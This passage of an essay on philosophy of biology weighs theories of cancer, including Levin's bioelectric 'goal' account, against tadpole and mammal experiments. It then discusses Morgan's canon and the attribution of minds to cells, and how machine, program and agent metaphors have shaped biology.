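Three other accounts explain cancer without assuming that cells have the goal of maintaining an organ. Somatic mutation theory, the dominant view, says that cancer begins when a body cell acquires mutations that help it multiply. Its descendants acquire more, and natural selection favours the clones (groups of cells descended from one cell) that grow fastest. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, who work at Tufts, like Levin, propose the tissue organisation field theory. They think all cells multiply and move unless something stops them, and that cancer begins when a tissue's structure no longer restrains them.

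The last account comes from evolutionary biology, where Athena Aktipis and colleagues describe cancer as cheating in *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015). Cells in a body limit their own division, die when they should, share resources, divide the work and maintain the material between them. Cancer cells break these rules and leave more descendants than cells that follow them.

| Account | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
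|---|---|---|
| Somatic mutation | Mutations help one cell's descendants outgrow the rest | Causes of mutation cause cancer, and blocking the mutated genes' products slows it |
| Tissue organisation field | A tissue stops restraining its cells | Damaged surroundings can make undamaged cells cancerous, and healthy surroundings can make cancer cells normal |
| Cheating | Uncooperative cells leave more descendants | Cancer-like growths occur in many kinds of organism, and bodies evolve defences against them |
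| Shrunken goals | A cell loses contact with the tissue's network | Breaking communication between cells can trigger cancer and restoring it can suppress cancer, even at a distance |

These accounts overlap. Someone who thinks that cancer cells cheat will usually also think that mutations make them do it.

### Cheating without an aim

The theory only requires "cheating" cells to differ from others in how many descendants they leave, although the word suggests intent. The reason cells in one body normally cooperate helps explain why.

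In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues distinguish between organisms that form when dividing cells stay together and organisms that form when separate cells come together. Humans are the first kind. All our cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry the same genes apart from new mutations. Only the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, can pass those genes to a child. A gene that makes damaged skin cells kill themselves can spread because it keeps the body healthier, and the body's eggs or sperm carry the same gene. A mutant skin cell may leave millions of descendants, but they normally die with the body.

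When cells of the amoeba *Dictyostelium* starve, they gather into a mass. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top of it. The cells may belong to different strains, and some strains contribute less to the stalk and so leave more spores.

A simple calculation shows how cheating can work inside a body. Suppose that normal cells divide exactly as often as they die, while divisions in a mutant clone exceed deaths by a fraction *s* each day. If *r* is the ratio of mutant to normal cells, then after *t* days

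*r*(*t*) = *r*(0) × e^(*st*)

If *s* is 1% and the mutants begin as one cell in a million, they will be as numerous as the normal cells after about 1,380 days, just under four years. The equation has no term for what a cell is trying to do. The mutant might just have a broken switch that normally stops division.

Newman and colleagues take seriously the idea that cells are agents, but they treat some cell division as automatic. For example, they say an amoeba has no choice about dividing when it reaches a certain mass.

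A clone can grow large without having an advantage. Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) point out in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* that when cells divide and die at random, some clones become much larger than others by luck.

### The case for mutations, and against it

The best evidence for somatic mutation theory comes from people who inherit a damaged gene. Children with one faulty copy of the gene *RB1* have roughly a 90% chance of developing retinoblastoma, an eye cancer that is otherwise very rare. People with xeroderma pigmentosum, who can't properly repair the damage that sunlight does to DNA, often get skin cancer in childhood. Sunlight and tobacco smoke also leave recognisable patterns of mutations in tumours.

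Some drugs also work by blocking the products of mutated genes. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and create a gene for an abnormal protein, BCR-ABL. The drug imatinib blocks this protein, and about 83% of the patients who started on it in its main trial were alive ten years later. When the drug stops working, it is often because a new mutation has changed the protein. It is hard to see why such mutations would help the leukaemia if it didn't depend on the protein. Huang and colleagues accept that simple Darwinian selection is probably at work here, but deny that this shows how tumours acquire all their complex traits.

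Their main objection is that mutations and cancer often don't occur together. Some rhabdomyosarcomas and ependymomas, which are cancers of soft tissue and of the nervous system, have few or no mutations in common. Healthy tissue, however, contains many mutations that supposedly drive cancer. In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people. They estimated that between 18% and 32% of the cells carried a cancer-gene mutation that selection had favoured. Huang and colleagues add that the abnormal patches of oesophagus called Barrett's oesophagus often carry such mutations, yet only about 1% become cancer.

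Mutation theorists have a good answer to this, because they generally think that a cancer needs several mutations. Suppose it needs five, each occurring independently in 1% of cells. About one cell in 20 would have at least one of them, but only one in ten billion would have all five. These figures are made up but not absurd, and they imply that many cells in healthy tissue should carry driver mutations. Mutation theorists have more difficulty explaining the tumours with no mutations in common.

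Huang and colleagues also object that the fastest-growing clone rarely takes over a tumour, which may contain thousands of genetically different clones. Mutation theorists reply that all the cells in a tumour often share some early mutations, and that these started the cancer before the clones diverged. Huang and colleagues answer that shared mutations may only show which cells are related. They are right that shared ancestry doesn't prove causation, but their objection is weak for BCR-ABL, because blocking the protein treats the disease.

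The evidence from carcinogens, substances that cause cancer, is also mixed. *Tumor and the Microenvironment* argues that most powerful carcinogens do not cause mutations. In a classic experiment, mice treated with a mutagen developed skin tumours only after repeated treatment with an irritant that didn't damage DNA. The usual explanation is that the mutagen creates abnormal cells and the irritant makes them multiply. But according to Huang and colleagues, tumours also develop when the treatments are given in the reverse order. A mutation theorist can reply that irritated skin might stay abnormal long enough to help cells that mutate later. This seems plausible, but it makes the state of the tissue part of the cause.

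Mike Stratton, a leading researcher on cancer mutations, has made a similar concession. His team looked for a distinctive pattern of mutations in oesophageal cancers from places where the disease is common and didn't find one. He concluded that some chemicals may raise the risk of cancer without directly causing mutations.

Huang and colleagues want to replace the mutation theory with both Soto and Sonnenschein's theory about tissues and the idea that cancer is an attractor, a stable pattern of gene activity, in a cell's gene regulatory network. On this view, the network has many such patterns that healthy cells never enter. Stress, inflammation or chance can push a cell into one of them, where it stays. Some of these unused patterns may be left over from earlier stages of development or evolution, which would explain why cancer cells often resemble embryonic cells or free-living single cells.

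Mutations still have a role in this theory, because they can lower the barrier between a healthy pattern and a cancerous one. Huang and colleagues call this a "convoluted sense" in which mutations can cause cancer. But if a mutation makes cancer much more likely in this way, most people would simply call it a cause. Their argument shows that mutations alone do not fully explain cancer, which is a weaker claim than the one in their paper's title.

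### When healthy tissue restrains cancer cells

The most famous evidence that a cancer cell's surroundings affect how it behaves is a 1975 experiment by Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee. They injected cells from a mouse teratocarcinoma, a cancer of embryo-like cells, into early mouse embryos. The tumour had been growing in laboratory mice for eight years. Of the first 14 normal animals they examined, three had tumour-derived cells in many of their tissues. Some of these cells had become working sperm.

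Huang and colleagues describe the injected cells as mutated, but also explain that such tumours came from normal embryos implanted in the testicle, so it is unclear whether any mutation had made the cells cancerous. The mice are better evidence that a cancer can begin without a mutation than that healthy tissue can overcome a mutation.

Liver cancer is a more ordinary case. Cancer cells injected into the liver in a lump form a tumour. If the same number enters through the spleen, they reach the liver one by one, settle among normal cells and become part of the liver's normal structure. The cells are the same type in both experiments, so their genes alone can't explain the different results. A lump might protect the cancer cells from the influence of normal cells, which surround each scattered cell.

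Soto and Sonnenschein's group tested the reverse, whether damaged surroundings could make normal cells cancerous. They removed the epithelium, the layer that forms the milk ducts, from rats' mammary glands, leaving the supporting tissue, or stroma. They exposed some of the rats to a carcinogen, then transplanted epithelial cells into the glands. Some of these cells had been treated with the carcinogen in a dish. Tumours developed only where the stroma had been exposed, whether or not the transplanted cells had been. Treated cells in unexposed stroma formed normal ducts.

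This is strong evidence that the carcinogen acted through the stroma in this experiment. It doesn't show that the tumours needed no mutations, because the damaged stroma could have caused mutations later. Soto and Sonnenschein's group found that some healthy glands had mutations in one suspected gene, Ha-*ras*-1, and some tumours didn't. This counts against that gene as the cause, but not against mutations in general.

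A chemically inert material causes tumours in animals when researchers implant it as rods, but not when they implant the same amount as powder. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rods keep wounding or straining the tissue.

All of this fits Levin's view that cells need contact with a healthy tissue. It fits Soto and Sonnenschein's theory equally well, and theirs doesn't require a stored picture of the organ. They don't object to goals in biology generally, and in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) they write that organisms have the goal of staying alive and that single cells can be agents. But in their theory of cancer, cells don't have the goal of maintaining an organ such as the liver or breast.

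### Voltage and tumours in tadpoles

Levin's account makes the more specific prediction that cells' electrical communication affects whether they form tumours. His laboratory tested this on frog embryos injected with RNA from cancer-causing genes. Many such embryos develop lumps of disorganised, fast-dividing cells that attract blood vessels. *An oncologist's friend* reports that three independent groups produced these growths in the late 1990s, so the growths themselves are not unique to Levin's laboratory.

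Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, found that cells became depolarised before forming these growths, so voltage could reveal where they would appear. Adding ion channels that made the cells more negative inside suppressed the growths. *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* later reports using light-controlled channels to remove growths that had already formed.

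Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether the voltage of distant cells, and not only a cell's own voltage, can affect how it grows. They injected a cancer gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo and a potassium channel into a cell far from it. The channel made the second cell's descendants more negative inside. The proportion of embryos with growths fell by 29% for one cancer gene and by 35% or more for another. Adding chloride to the water, which also makes cells more negative, reduced growths from a third gene by 37.5%. The protein made by the cancer gene was often still abundant in embryos without growths, so its presence was not enough to cause one.

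Chernet and Levin's proposed explanation has little to do with a shared anatomical goal. Bacteria in the embryo make butyrate, a chemical that can slow cell division. Chernet and Levin suggest that making distant cells more negative inside drives these bacteria toward the cells with the cancer gene, which then take up more butyrate. In support of this, one antibiotic raised the number of embryos with growths by 32%. The explanation remains tentative because they couldn't track butyrate inside living embryos. If it is right, the distant cells suppress tumours by changing where bacteria gather, without giving the cancer cells any information about the shape of the body.

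A year later, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) tested gap junctions directly in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*. They injected a cancer gene into one side of the embryo and used an altered protein to block gap junctions in different places. Blocking the junctions led to fewer tumours, whereas Levin's account in its simplest form predicts that isolated cells should form more.

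| Gap junctions | Change in the share of embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 35% had tumours |
| Blocked on the tumour's side | Down 6.6 percentage points |
| Blocked on the opposite side | Down 15.8 points |
| Blocked on both sides | Down 5.8 points |
| Made more open on the opposite side or throughout | Up 6.4 to 11.4 points |

The tumours were also connected to healthy cells. A dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from tumour cells into normal tissue in all five embryos that Chernet and colleagues tested.

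To explain these results, Chernet and colleagues built a model in which the left and right sides of the embryo take turns sending each other signals to divide more slowly. A side that can't detect the signal sends a stronger one. The model fitted the results well, as expected, since it was designed to explain them. More impressively, it predicted that blocking junctions would matter more if the blocked cells and the cancer gene were on the left and right of the embryo than if they were on its back and belly, and an experiment confirmed this. If the model contains anything like a goal, it is to keep the two sides dividing at about the same rate, which falls far short of a plan for an organ.

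Other evidence supports Levin's view. Most tumour cells in patients make fewer gap-junction proteins than normal cells do, and mice without one of these proteins get 25 times as many liver tumours. But some breast cancers and melanomas use gap junctions to spread. Chernet and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections may matter more than the number of connections. That may be true, but it weakens the original prediction. If both more and less communication can suppress tumours, an experimenter needs to know in advance which will do so in a particular tissue.

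Levin's best evidence may be an experiment that involved no cancer gene. When his laboratory depolarised certain cells in normal tadpoles, pigment cells elsewhere multiplied, changed shape and invaded blood vessels, as melanoma cells do. In each animal, either all the pigment cells changed or none did, which Levin describes as a group decision. The result counts against the view that such behaviour always begins with a mutation. But the signal involves serotonin, a chemical that can travel through the body. If enough of it reached all the pigment cells, they would change together without a group decision.

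Most of the evidence from mammals is about differences in voltage. According to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, normal human breast cells rest at about −60 millivolts, compared with −13 for breast cancer cells from patients. The difference could be a result of cancer rather than a cause. According to the review *Cancer*, cancer genes change cells' voltage, and in some settings these changes also affect how malignant the cells become. In 2014 Chernet and Levin left to future work the question of whether the voltage of distant cells affects tumors in mammals. They noted that some drugs already approved for epilepsy act on ion channels and might be worth trying.

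Doctors treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with alternating electric fields, and a large trial found that this treatment lengthened patients' lives. Researchers think the fields work mainly by disrupting cells as they divide. The fields don't reconnect cancer cells to healthy tissue, so their success is not evidence for Levin's theory.

### Does any prediction need goals?

Levin's idea encouraged his laboratory to look for electrical effects far from a tumour, which few cancer researchers were doing. But to judge whether cancer cells have lost a goal, we need to know whether his account predicts anything that the others don't.

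Evidence that a distant part of the body can affect a tumor isn't enough to show that cancer is a failure of cells to follow the body's goals. Prostate cancer often shrinks after surgeons remove the testicles, because it depends on hormones that the testicles release. We can explain this without saying that the prostate has a goal. Evidence that voltage affects cancer isn't enough either, since voltage could be one of the ways a tissue restrains its cells. A mutation in the gene for an ion channel could also change the voltage.

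Making a cancer cell normal does not show that it has recovered a larger goal. Doctors treat one kind of leukaemia with a drug related to vitamin A, usually alongside arsenic. The drug makes the immature cells develop into ordinary white blood cells by acting on an abnormal protein inside them, without reconnecting them to an electrical network.

Natural selection can explain why cancer cells are so short-sighted that they kill the body they live in, though Levin might say that only his account does. Selection has no foresight, so a clone can spread today even if its success will destroy it next year. A few cancers do outlive their hosts, including one that has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years, mainly during mating. Levin mentions transmissible tumours as rare exceptions, but the evolutionary account explains them easily. The dog cancer survived because its cells could reach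 new hosts, and there is no reason to think they began to pursue longer-term goals.

Communication doesn't guarantee cooperation, either. Neighbouring colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse and share a blood supply, and stem cells from one sometimes take over the other's reproductive organs. We would expect this if cooperation depends partly on shared genes, but it is harder to explain if being connected is what makes cells work for the same self.

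The goal account makes one prediction that restraint alone does not explain. If reconnected cancer cells share the tissue's target, they should help to build whatever the organ lacks, stop when it is complete, and stop at a different point if researchers change the target. A tissue that only holds back growth would restrain the cells whether or not the organ was finished. But growth signals that fade as an organ nears its normal size could produce the same behaviour, so researchers would still have to find what the tissue compares with its present shape.

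The tadpole experiments could not test this, because Chernet and Levin counted how many embryos had growths. To test it, they would also need to follow the cells that carried a cancer gene but formed no growth, and see whether those cells replaced missing tissue after an injury.

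## Is it safer to assume that cells have no minds?

Until somebody runs such tests, biologists have to decide what to assume about cells. Many think it is safest to assume that a cell has no mind unless an experiment shows otherwise. Levin thinks this caution does harm, because it keeps researchers from noticing abilities that doctors could use. The usual justification for caution is Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed for the study of animals.

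### Morgan and the kitchen clock

The rule appears in Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). He wrote that we may not interpret an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" when it could also come from "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". For example, his dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and learned from the result, though a visitor might have thought that it understood latches.

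The canon comes at the end of a chapter on how we can know about other minds. Morgan thought that we know only our own minds directly and have to interpret all others by comparison. He imagined an intelligent chronometer, a precise clock driven by a spring, that studies the psychology of other timepieces. When it opens other chronometers and finds works like its own, it infers that their minds are similar too. When it opens a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum, it declines to give an opinion. Morgan compared insects, worms and even amoebae to the kitchen clock. So he advised suspending judgement about a single cell rather than assuming that it has no mind.

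In a later edition, Morgan added that his canon allows a higher explanation if we have "independent evidence" that the animal is capable of it. Once other experiments have shown that chimpanzees can plan, researchers don't have to explain away every new case of apparent planning. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, takes the rule to mean that researchers should prefer a process they know the animal has to one it may not have. This works well for *E. coli*, because biologists know how its receptors control its tumbling. It gives less guidance about how a newt regrows a leg, because nobody has a complete lower explanation yet.

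### Why prefer the lower explanation?

Most people now defend Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. Thomas thinks they misread it, and the 1894 text supports him. Morgan thought that crediting an animal with reason was often the simpler explanation, and he denied that simplicity was a reliable sign of truth. A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages. Similarly, "the tissue wants to make a head" is simpler than any account of ion channels and Wnt signalling.

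It is also unclear what to count when judging simplicity. In 2005 the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes may include more mental processes. Suppose people and chimpanzees can solve the same puzzle, and people do it by understanding causes. If chimpanzees do too, they have richer minds, but a single change in a common ancestor could explain the ability in both species. If chimpanzees rely on association alone, evolution must have produced the ability twice, in different ways.

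Morgan's own defence was that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a given animal may belong to a lineage in which the higher ones never appeared. He expected faculties to vary with each species' way of life, so a dog might surpass a person in one and lack another completely. Anyone who credits an animal with a particular faculty therefore needs evidence about that animal.

Morgan also considered the objection that a faculty in higher animals must have existed in rudimentary form in lower ones. Levin argues similarly that whatever true goals are, primitive versions must have come first. Morgan answered that the objection holds only if higher faculties cannot evolve out of lower ones. Feathers, a precursor of flight, existed before any feathered animal could fly. The precursor of a goal may likewise have been something other than a primitive goal.

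Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies a similar argument to development. Every person starts as a single cell, so anyone who says that people have goals and fertilised eggs don't must explain when the goals appeared. But a trait that is absent from the egg, such as teeth, can form gradually, without a precise first moment.

A third defence is that the canon corrects for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that lack them. A preference for lower explanations could offset this temptation by biasing judgement in the opposite direction. In a report on biological agency, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes footage of cells and admits that the story viewers impose on it feels "dangerously anthropomorphic", but then asks why we should rule out purposes in simpler organisms if we accept them in ourselves.

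Morgan's canon helps only if people always err by attributing too much mind. They may do so when they watch a film of one cell chasing another, but attribute too little to a tissue that sits still. The Levin Lab suggests that living things also solve problems in gene activity and body chemistry, which we find hard to picture. If so, the canon would correct our mistakes about the filmed cell but make our mistakes about the tissue worse.

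### Doing without a default

The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed in 2008 that researchers drop Morgan's canon and follow the evidence. If the evidence gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another, they should accept neither, regardless of which one assumes higher mental abilities. This seems the best rule for deciding what to believe. It also matches Morgan's treatment of the kitchen clock better than the canon does.

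Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss made a related point about statistics in 2014. In a standard test, researchers start from a null hypothesis, often that the animal lacks the ability being tested, and check whether the data are surprising enough to reject it. If they aren't, the researchers have failed to find the ability but haven't shown that it is absent. The same limit applies to the failed repeat of the pea experiment. Andrews and Huss concluded that the method is not biased when used properly, but that researchers can introduce bias when they choose the null hypothesis or treat a false discovery as worse than a missed one.

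Another philosopher, Cameron Buckner, argued in 2013 that sceptics often compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought, a mistake he called anthropofabulation. People often act without reflection, like a driver who absent-mindedly takes the road to work on a day off. If a critic says that a tissue can't have a goal because it doesn't reflect on one, many human goals would fail the same test. This answers a bad objection to goals in tissues, but it isn't evidence that tissues have them. The comparison with people is also limited, because even the absent-minded driver could say where he had meant to go and would turn round when he noticed his mistake.

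Philosophers may also be criticizing a stricter rule than the one scientists use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who did not seem to treat Morgan's canon as a way to separate associative learning from cognition.

### From apes to cells

In 1997 the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term anthropodenial for rejecting in advance the idea that humans and other animals share traits. Chimpanzees often kiss and embrace after a fight, which de Waal called reconciliation. He argued that when closely related species behave alike, the same mental processes probably produce the behavior. This is Sober's reasoning about evolutionary changes, and it is persuasive for chimpanzees because their ancestors separated from ours only several million years ago.

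The argument that related species with similar behaviour share mental processes is much weaker for bacteria, since our last common ancestor with them lived more than three billion years ago. The argument also depends on similar behaviour. A flatworm fragment that regrows its head is not doing anything that people do when they pursue a goal, so there is no shared behaviour for a shared mental process to explain.

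Our cells are very closely related to us, but that can't establish that a skin cell shares the abilities of a brain. A person's skin cells and neurons come from the same fertilised egg and still do very different jobs.

The parts from which brains evolved give Levin better evidence. Ion channels and other components are older than neurons, so many of those in skin and brain cells are homologous (similar because of common ancestry). However, homologous parts can have different uses. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor that could not fly, and wings evolved separately in each lineage.

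*Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail, are another example. Flies, mice and many other animals share them, but Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out that a coconut crab looks nothing like a star-nosed mole despite having the same basic set of genes. To show that a capacity is homologous, researchers would have to trace the capacity itself through related lineages and rule out independent evolution. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also mention the philosopher Carrie Figdor's complaint that models of behaviour as feedback leave out such relationships.

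The history of *Hox* genes is also awkward for sceptics. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had called the search for homologous genes in distantly related animals "quite futile". Biologists who accepted this had no reason to look for such genes, and finding them was one of the main discoveries about how bodies develop.

### The price of each mistake

Levin thinks biology is making this kind of mistake about goals. He calls it teleophobia, which the Levin Lab defines as an unwarranted fear of ascribing too much agency, combined with a lack of concern about ascribing too little. He says it leads to Type 2 errors, in which researchers miss something real, and that these have a "huge opportunity cost" for medicine, engineering and ethics. For example, if gene networks in living cells can be conditioned as they are in computer models, doctors might be able to overcome some drug resistance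 by changing the timing of doses. They won't find out if everyone assumes that a network can only be changed by rewiring it.

Morgan, by contrast, thought that an ungenerous view of a neighbour's motives could seriously harm the neighbour, but that underestimating an animal's faculties would do hardly any harm. This is hard to accept for animals that can suffer, and Levin is right that it could also be wrong for tissues.

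Levin goes too far when he says that there is no such thing as anthropomorphising. He argues that humans have no unique essence that other things completely lack, but a trait that comes in degrees can still be exaggerated, as when someone credits a tick with a dog's memory. He accepts this elsewhere, since he wants experiments to find the correct level for each system and to limit extravagant claims. The Levin Lab even credits a bowling ball with a tiny goal, because an engineer who builds a roller coaster has to get the car up the hill but can rely on it to come down by itself. By that standard, every cell has a goal, as does the marble in its bowl, and we could only be wrong about how much of a goal it is.

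A small calculation can show when it is better to risk one mistake than the other. Let *p* be the probability that a tissue has a stored target that doctors could reset. Let *M* be the cost of missing a target that exists, and *F* the cost of acting on one that doesn't. Then

expected cost of assuming a target = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of assuming none = *p* × *M*

Assuming a target has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). The figures in the table are all invented. *M* is always 50, for the loss of a useful treatment. *F* is 1 for a failed laboratory project and 200 for giving patients a useless treatment in place of one that works.

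| Decision | *p* | Cost of assuming a target | Cost of assuming none | Cheaper assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund a laboratory project | 10% | 0.9 | 5 | Target |
| Fund a laboratory project | 1% | 0.99 | 0.5 | None |
| Replace a working treatment | 10% | 180 | 5 | None |
| Replace a working treatment | 90% | 20 | 45 | Target |

The project is worth funding if the probability of a stored target is above about 2%, while replacing the treatment is worthwhile only if it is above 80%. A biologist who puts the probability at 10% should therefore fund the project and keep the treatment. An animal experiment that could settle the question at a cost of 1 would also be better than giving up on the treatment at an expected cost of 5.

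So neither assumption is safer in general. Levin's argument about costs is strong for cheap experiments with a large possible benefit, but anyone can make *M* larger by imagining a better cure, and a large enough *M* would justify funding almost anything. The calculation can also only guide decisions about what to do, because the value of a cure for cancer does not make it any more likely that tumour cells have lost a goal.

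The ethical risks of assuming that cells have no minds need a separate argument. Treating a tissue as a mere mechanism might wrong it if it can feel something. But if it has a goal only in the control-theory sense, it is hard to see how frustrating that goal would wrong it, any more than opening a window wrongs a thermostat. Levin's experiments concern control, not feeling, so they support his claim about medicine much better than his claim about ethics. Wrongly attributing minds to cells could also do ethical harm if concern for cells in a dish delayed research that would help patients.

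### In the laboratory and in print

Levin writes that scientists "should be comfortable with testing out a theory of mind" on complex systems. His critics can agree to this without accepting that cells have minds. A researcher can suppose that a tissue has a target, predict what will happen if a drug changes that target, and test the prediction. Morgan's canon allows this because it restricts only how researchers interpret an action.

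The philosopher of biology John Wilkins is a firm critic of basal cognition. In *Do bacteria think?*, Wilkins (2007) imagines someone who notices that the activity in an ants' nest resembles baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name is harmless until someone uses the official rules of baseball to draw conclusions about the ants. Wilkins thinks Lyon has made this mistake about cognition in bacteria. But he wants biologists to separate language that helps them think from the properties of the organisms, which still lets them talk about goals when they plan experiments.

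Wilkins once asked the bacteriologist James Shapiro what biologists would lose if they described bacteria in neutral terms. Wilkins himself thought they would lose nothing. That may be too strong for laboratory work. According to the Levin Lab, experimenters can get the same anatomical result with many different channels and ions if they produce the right voltage. The lab credits this finding to thinking about what the cells are keeping track of, and someone who had studied only one channel might not have thought to try another. Once the experiment is done, though, biologists can describe the result completely as an effect of voltage, which is all Wilkins would ask.

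Researchers still disagree about whether success in the laboratory justifies saying that the tissue has a goal. Morgan had already considered a version of this question. He granted that farmers, gamekeepers and horse-breakers manage animals very well by treating them as though they thought like people, but he denied that this made their view good enough for science. An interpretation can work in practice, he argued, and still be wrong about the animal's mind. Levin, by contrast, treats prediction and control as the test of whether the interpretation is right.

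Critics say it is a category error to ascribe cognition to things without brains. The Levin Lab replies that people would once have said the same about applying one set of physical laws to the earth and the heavens. Newton overcame that objection by showing that the same law of gravity correctly predicted the motion of falling objects and the moon. A comparable result in biology would be a model of learning, fitted to animals, that predicted without further adjustment how a tissue responded to a new schedule of training. That result would be a good reason to say the tissue had learned, though whether it had a goal would be a separate question.

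## How have machine, program and agent metaphors shaped biology?

Biologists were borrowing words from outside biology long before Levin attributed goals to tissues. They have described bodies as machines, genomes as computer programs, and genes and cells as agents with interests. In his 2018 book *The Third Lens*, Andrew Reynolds, a historian and philosopher of biology, describes metaphor as cell biology's third lens, in addition to the two in a microscope. Each metaphor has helped researchers make discoveries but has also led them to overlook something.

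### The body as a machine

In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes described animals as automata, self-moving machines like the clocks of his day. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who now works mainly on philosophy, told the podcaster Sheffield in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world* that clocks were the high technology of the time. He thinks people compare minds to computers today for much the same reason.

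By the 1990s biologists were comparing single molecules to machines. In 1998 the biochemist Bruce Alberts described the whole cell as a factory full of protein machines. The comparison fits some proteins well. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, has a central stalk inside a ring of larger parts. Paul Boyer had inferred from studies of how the enzyme's reactions proceed that the stalk probably turns like an axle. In 1997 Hiroyuki Noji and colleagues tested this by fixing the ring to glass and attaching a glowing filament to the stalk. When they added ATP, which runs the enzyme backwards, they saw the filament rotate in one direction.

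The machine metaphor also made floppy proteins easy to miss. Chemists had compared enzymes to locks since 1894, and biologists came to assume that a protein, like a machine part, needs a fixed shape to do its job. Many of them accepted only around 2000 that a large share of proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, and that these stretches do useful work, such as binding to several partners. Floppy proteins were also hard to study because the main method for finding a protein's structure requires crystals, which they rarely form.

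### The genome as a program

*E. coli* makes an enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. Some mutants make it all the time. In the late 1950s Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod moved working copies of the enzyme's gene and a second gene into bacteria that lacked both. The bacteria began making the enzyme almost at once but stopped an hour or two later, as though a product of the second gene had built up and switched the first one off. Jacob later recalled that watching his son vary the speed of a toy train with only an on-off switch helped persuade him that genes might work the same way.

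In 1961 Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". The same year, Ernst Mayr compared an organism's purposive behaviour to that of a computer. He later used the idea of a program to define teleonomy.

The word "program" came at the end of the work on lactose, so it can't have contributed much to the discovery of the switch. It probably contributed more to a later finding. In 1964 Richard Lockshin and Carroll Williams described the death of certain muscles in moths as programmed, which suggested that cells contain instructions for dying and that a mutation might disrupt those instructions. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 131 cells die during normal development. In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that almost all of them survived if either of two genes was faulty.

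Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, thought such language also led biologists to neglect the rest of the egg. In *Refiguring Life* (1995), she argued that geneticists talked as though genes did everything and the surrounding cell merely supplied materials. But a mother fruit fly puts RNA at one end of the egg, and before most of the embryo's own genes are active, the protein made from that RNA helps determine where the head will form. Geneticists had known since the 1920s that a mother's genes could affect her offspring this way, but few studied it until the 1970s. A lack of suitable methods may explain some of the delay.

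An even clearer case involves the related idea that DNA is a coded text. Lily Kay told its history in *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000). RNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and U, which make 64 possible three-letter words, but proteins contain only 20 standard amino acids. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant explanation. If the text has no punctuation, they reasoned, a word should make no sense when the cell starts reading at the wrong letter. That rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, because a run of one letter looks the same from any starting point. The other 60 words fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. Repeating any of these produces the other two out of step, so only one word in each group can have a meaning:

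(64 − 4) ÷ 3 = 20

The theory was wrong, even though it gave exactly the right number. In 1961 the biochemists Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made entirely of U to an extract of bacteria and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. The first word anyone deciphered was therefore made only of U, and the theory had predicted that such a word would be meaningless.

### Genes and cells as agents

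Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) treats genes as if they were trying to get as many copies of themselves as possible into later generations. Dawkins combined this with the older machine metaphor by describing living bodies as survival machines (quoted in Hbar Journal's *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*).

In 1989 David Haig and Mark Westoby used this way of thinking to predict that a gene might act differently depending on which parent it came from. A female may have offspring by several males. A gene that a fetus inherited from its mother has a 50% chance of being in each of her other offspring, but a gene from its father is unlikely to be in those with a different father. Selection therefore favors genes from fathers that make the fetus take more from its mother, and genes from mothers that limit how much it takes. In 1991 researchers reported that fetal mice mostly use only the father's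 copy of *Igf2*, a gene that promotes growth. Mice that inherited a broken copy from their father grew to about 60% of normal weight, while those that inherited one from their mother grew normally.

Haig and Westoby didn't need to believe that genes want anything, since one can restate their prediction entirely in terms of which genes leave more copies. But asking whose interests a gene serves made the prediction much easier to think of.

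The idea could also discourage research. In 1980 Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza argued that some DNA survives simply because it is good at copying itself around the genome, that it needs no other explanation, and that looking for one might be futile. They were probably right about most of this DNA. But in 2000 researchers reported that a gene left behind by an ancient virus makes a protein that fuses cells in the human placenta. Anyone strictly following Doolittle and Sapienza's advice would not have looked for such a use.

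Biologists also say that cells "decide". When a virus called lambda infects *E. coli*, it either multiplies and kills the cell or lies dormant in the cell's DNA. Lanying Zeng, Ido Golding and colleagues (2010) asked whether the cell makes this decision or each virus makes its own. They watched cells infected by several glowing viruses at once. The results fitted a model in which each virus "votes" separately, and the cell survives only if the vote for dormancy is unanimous. The voting is a metaphor, but researchers can test how many independent events determine the cell's fate.

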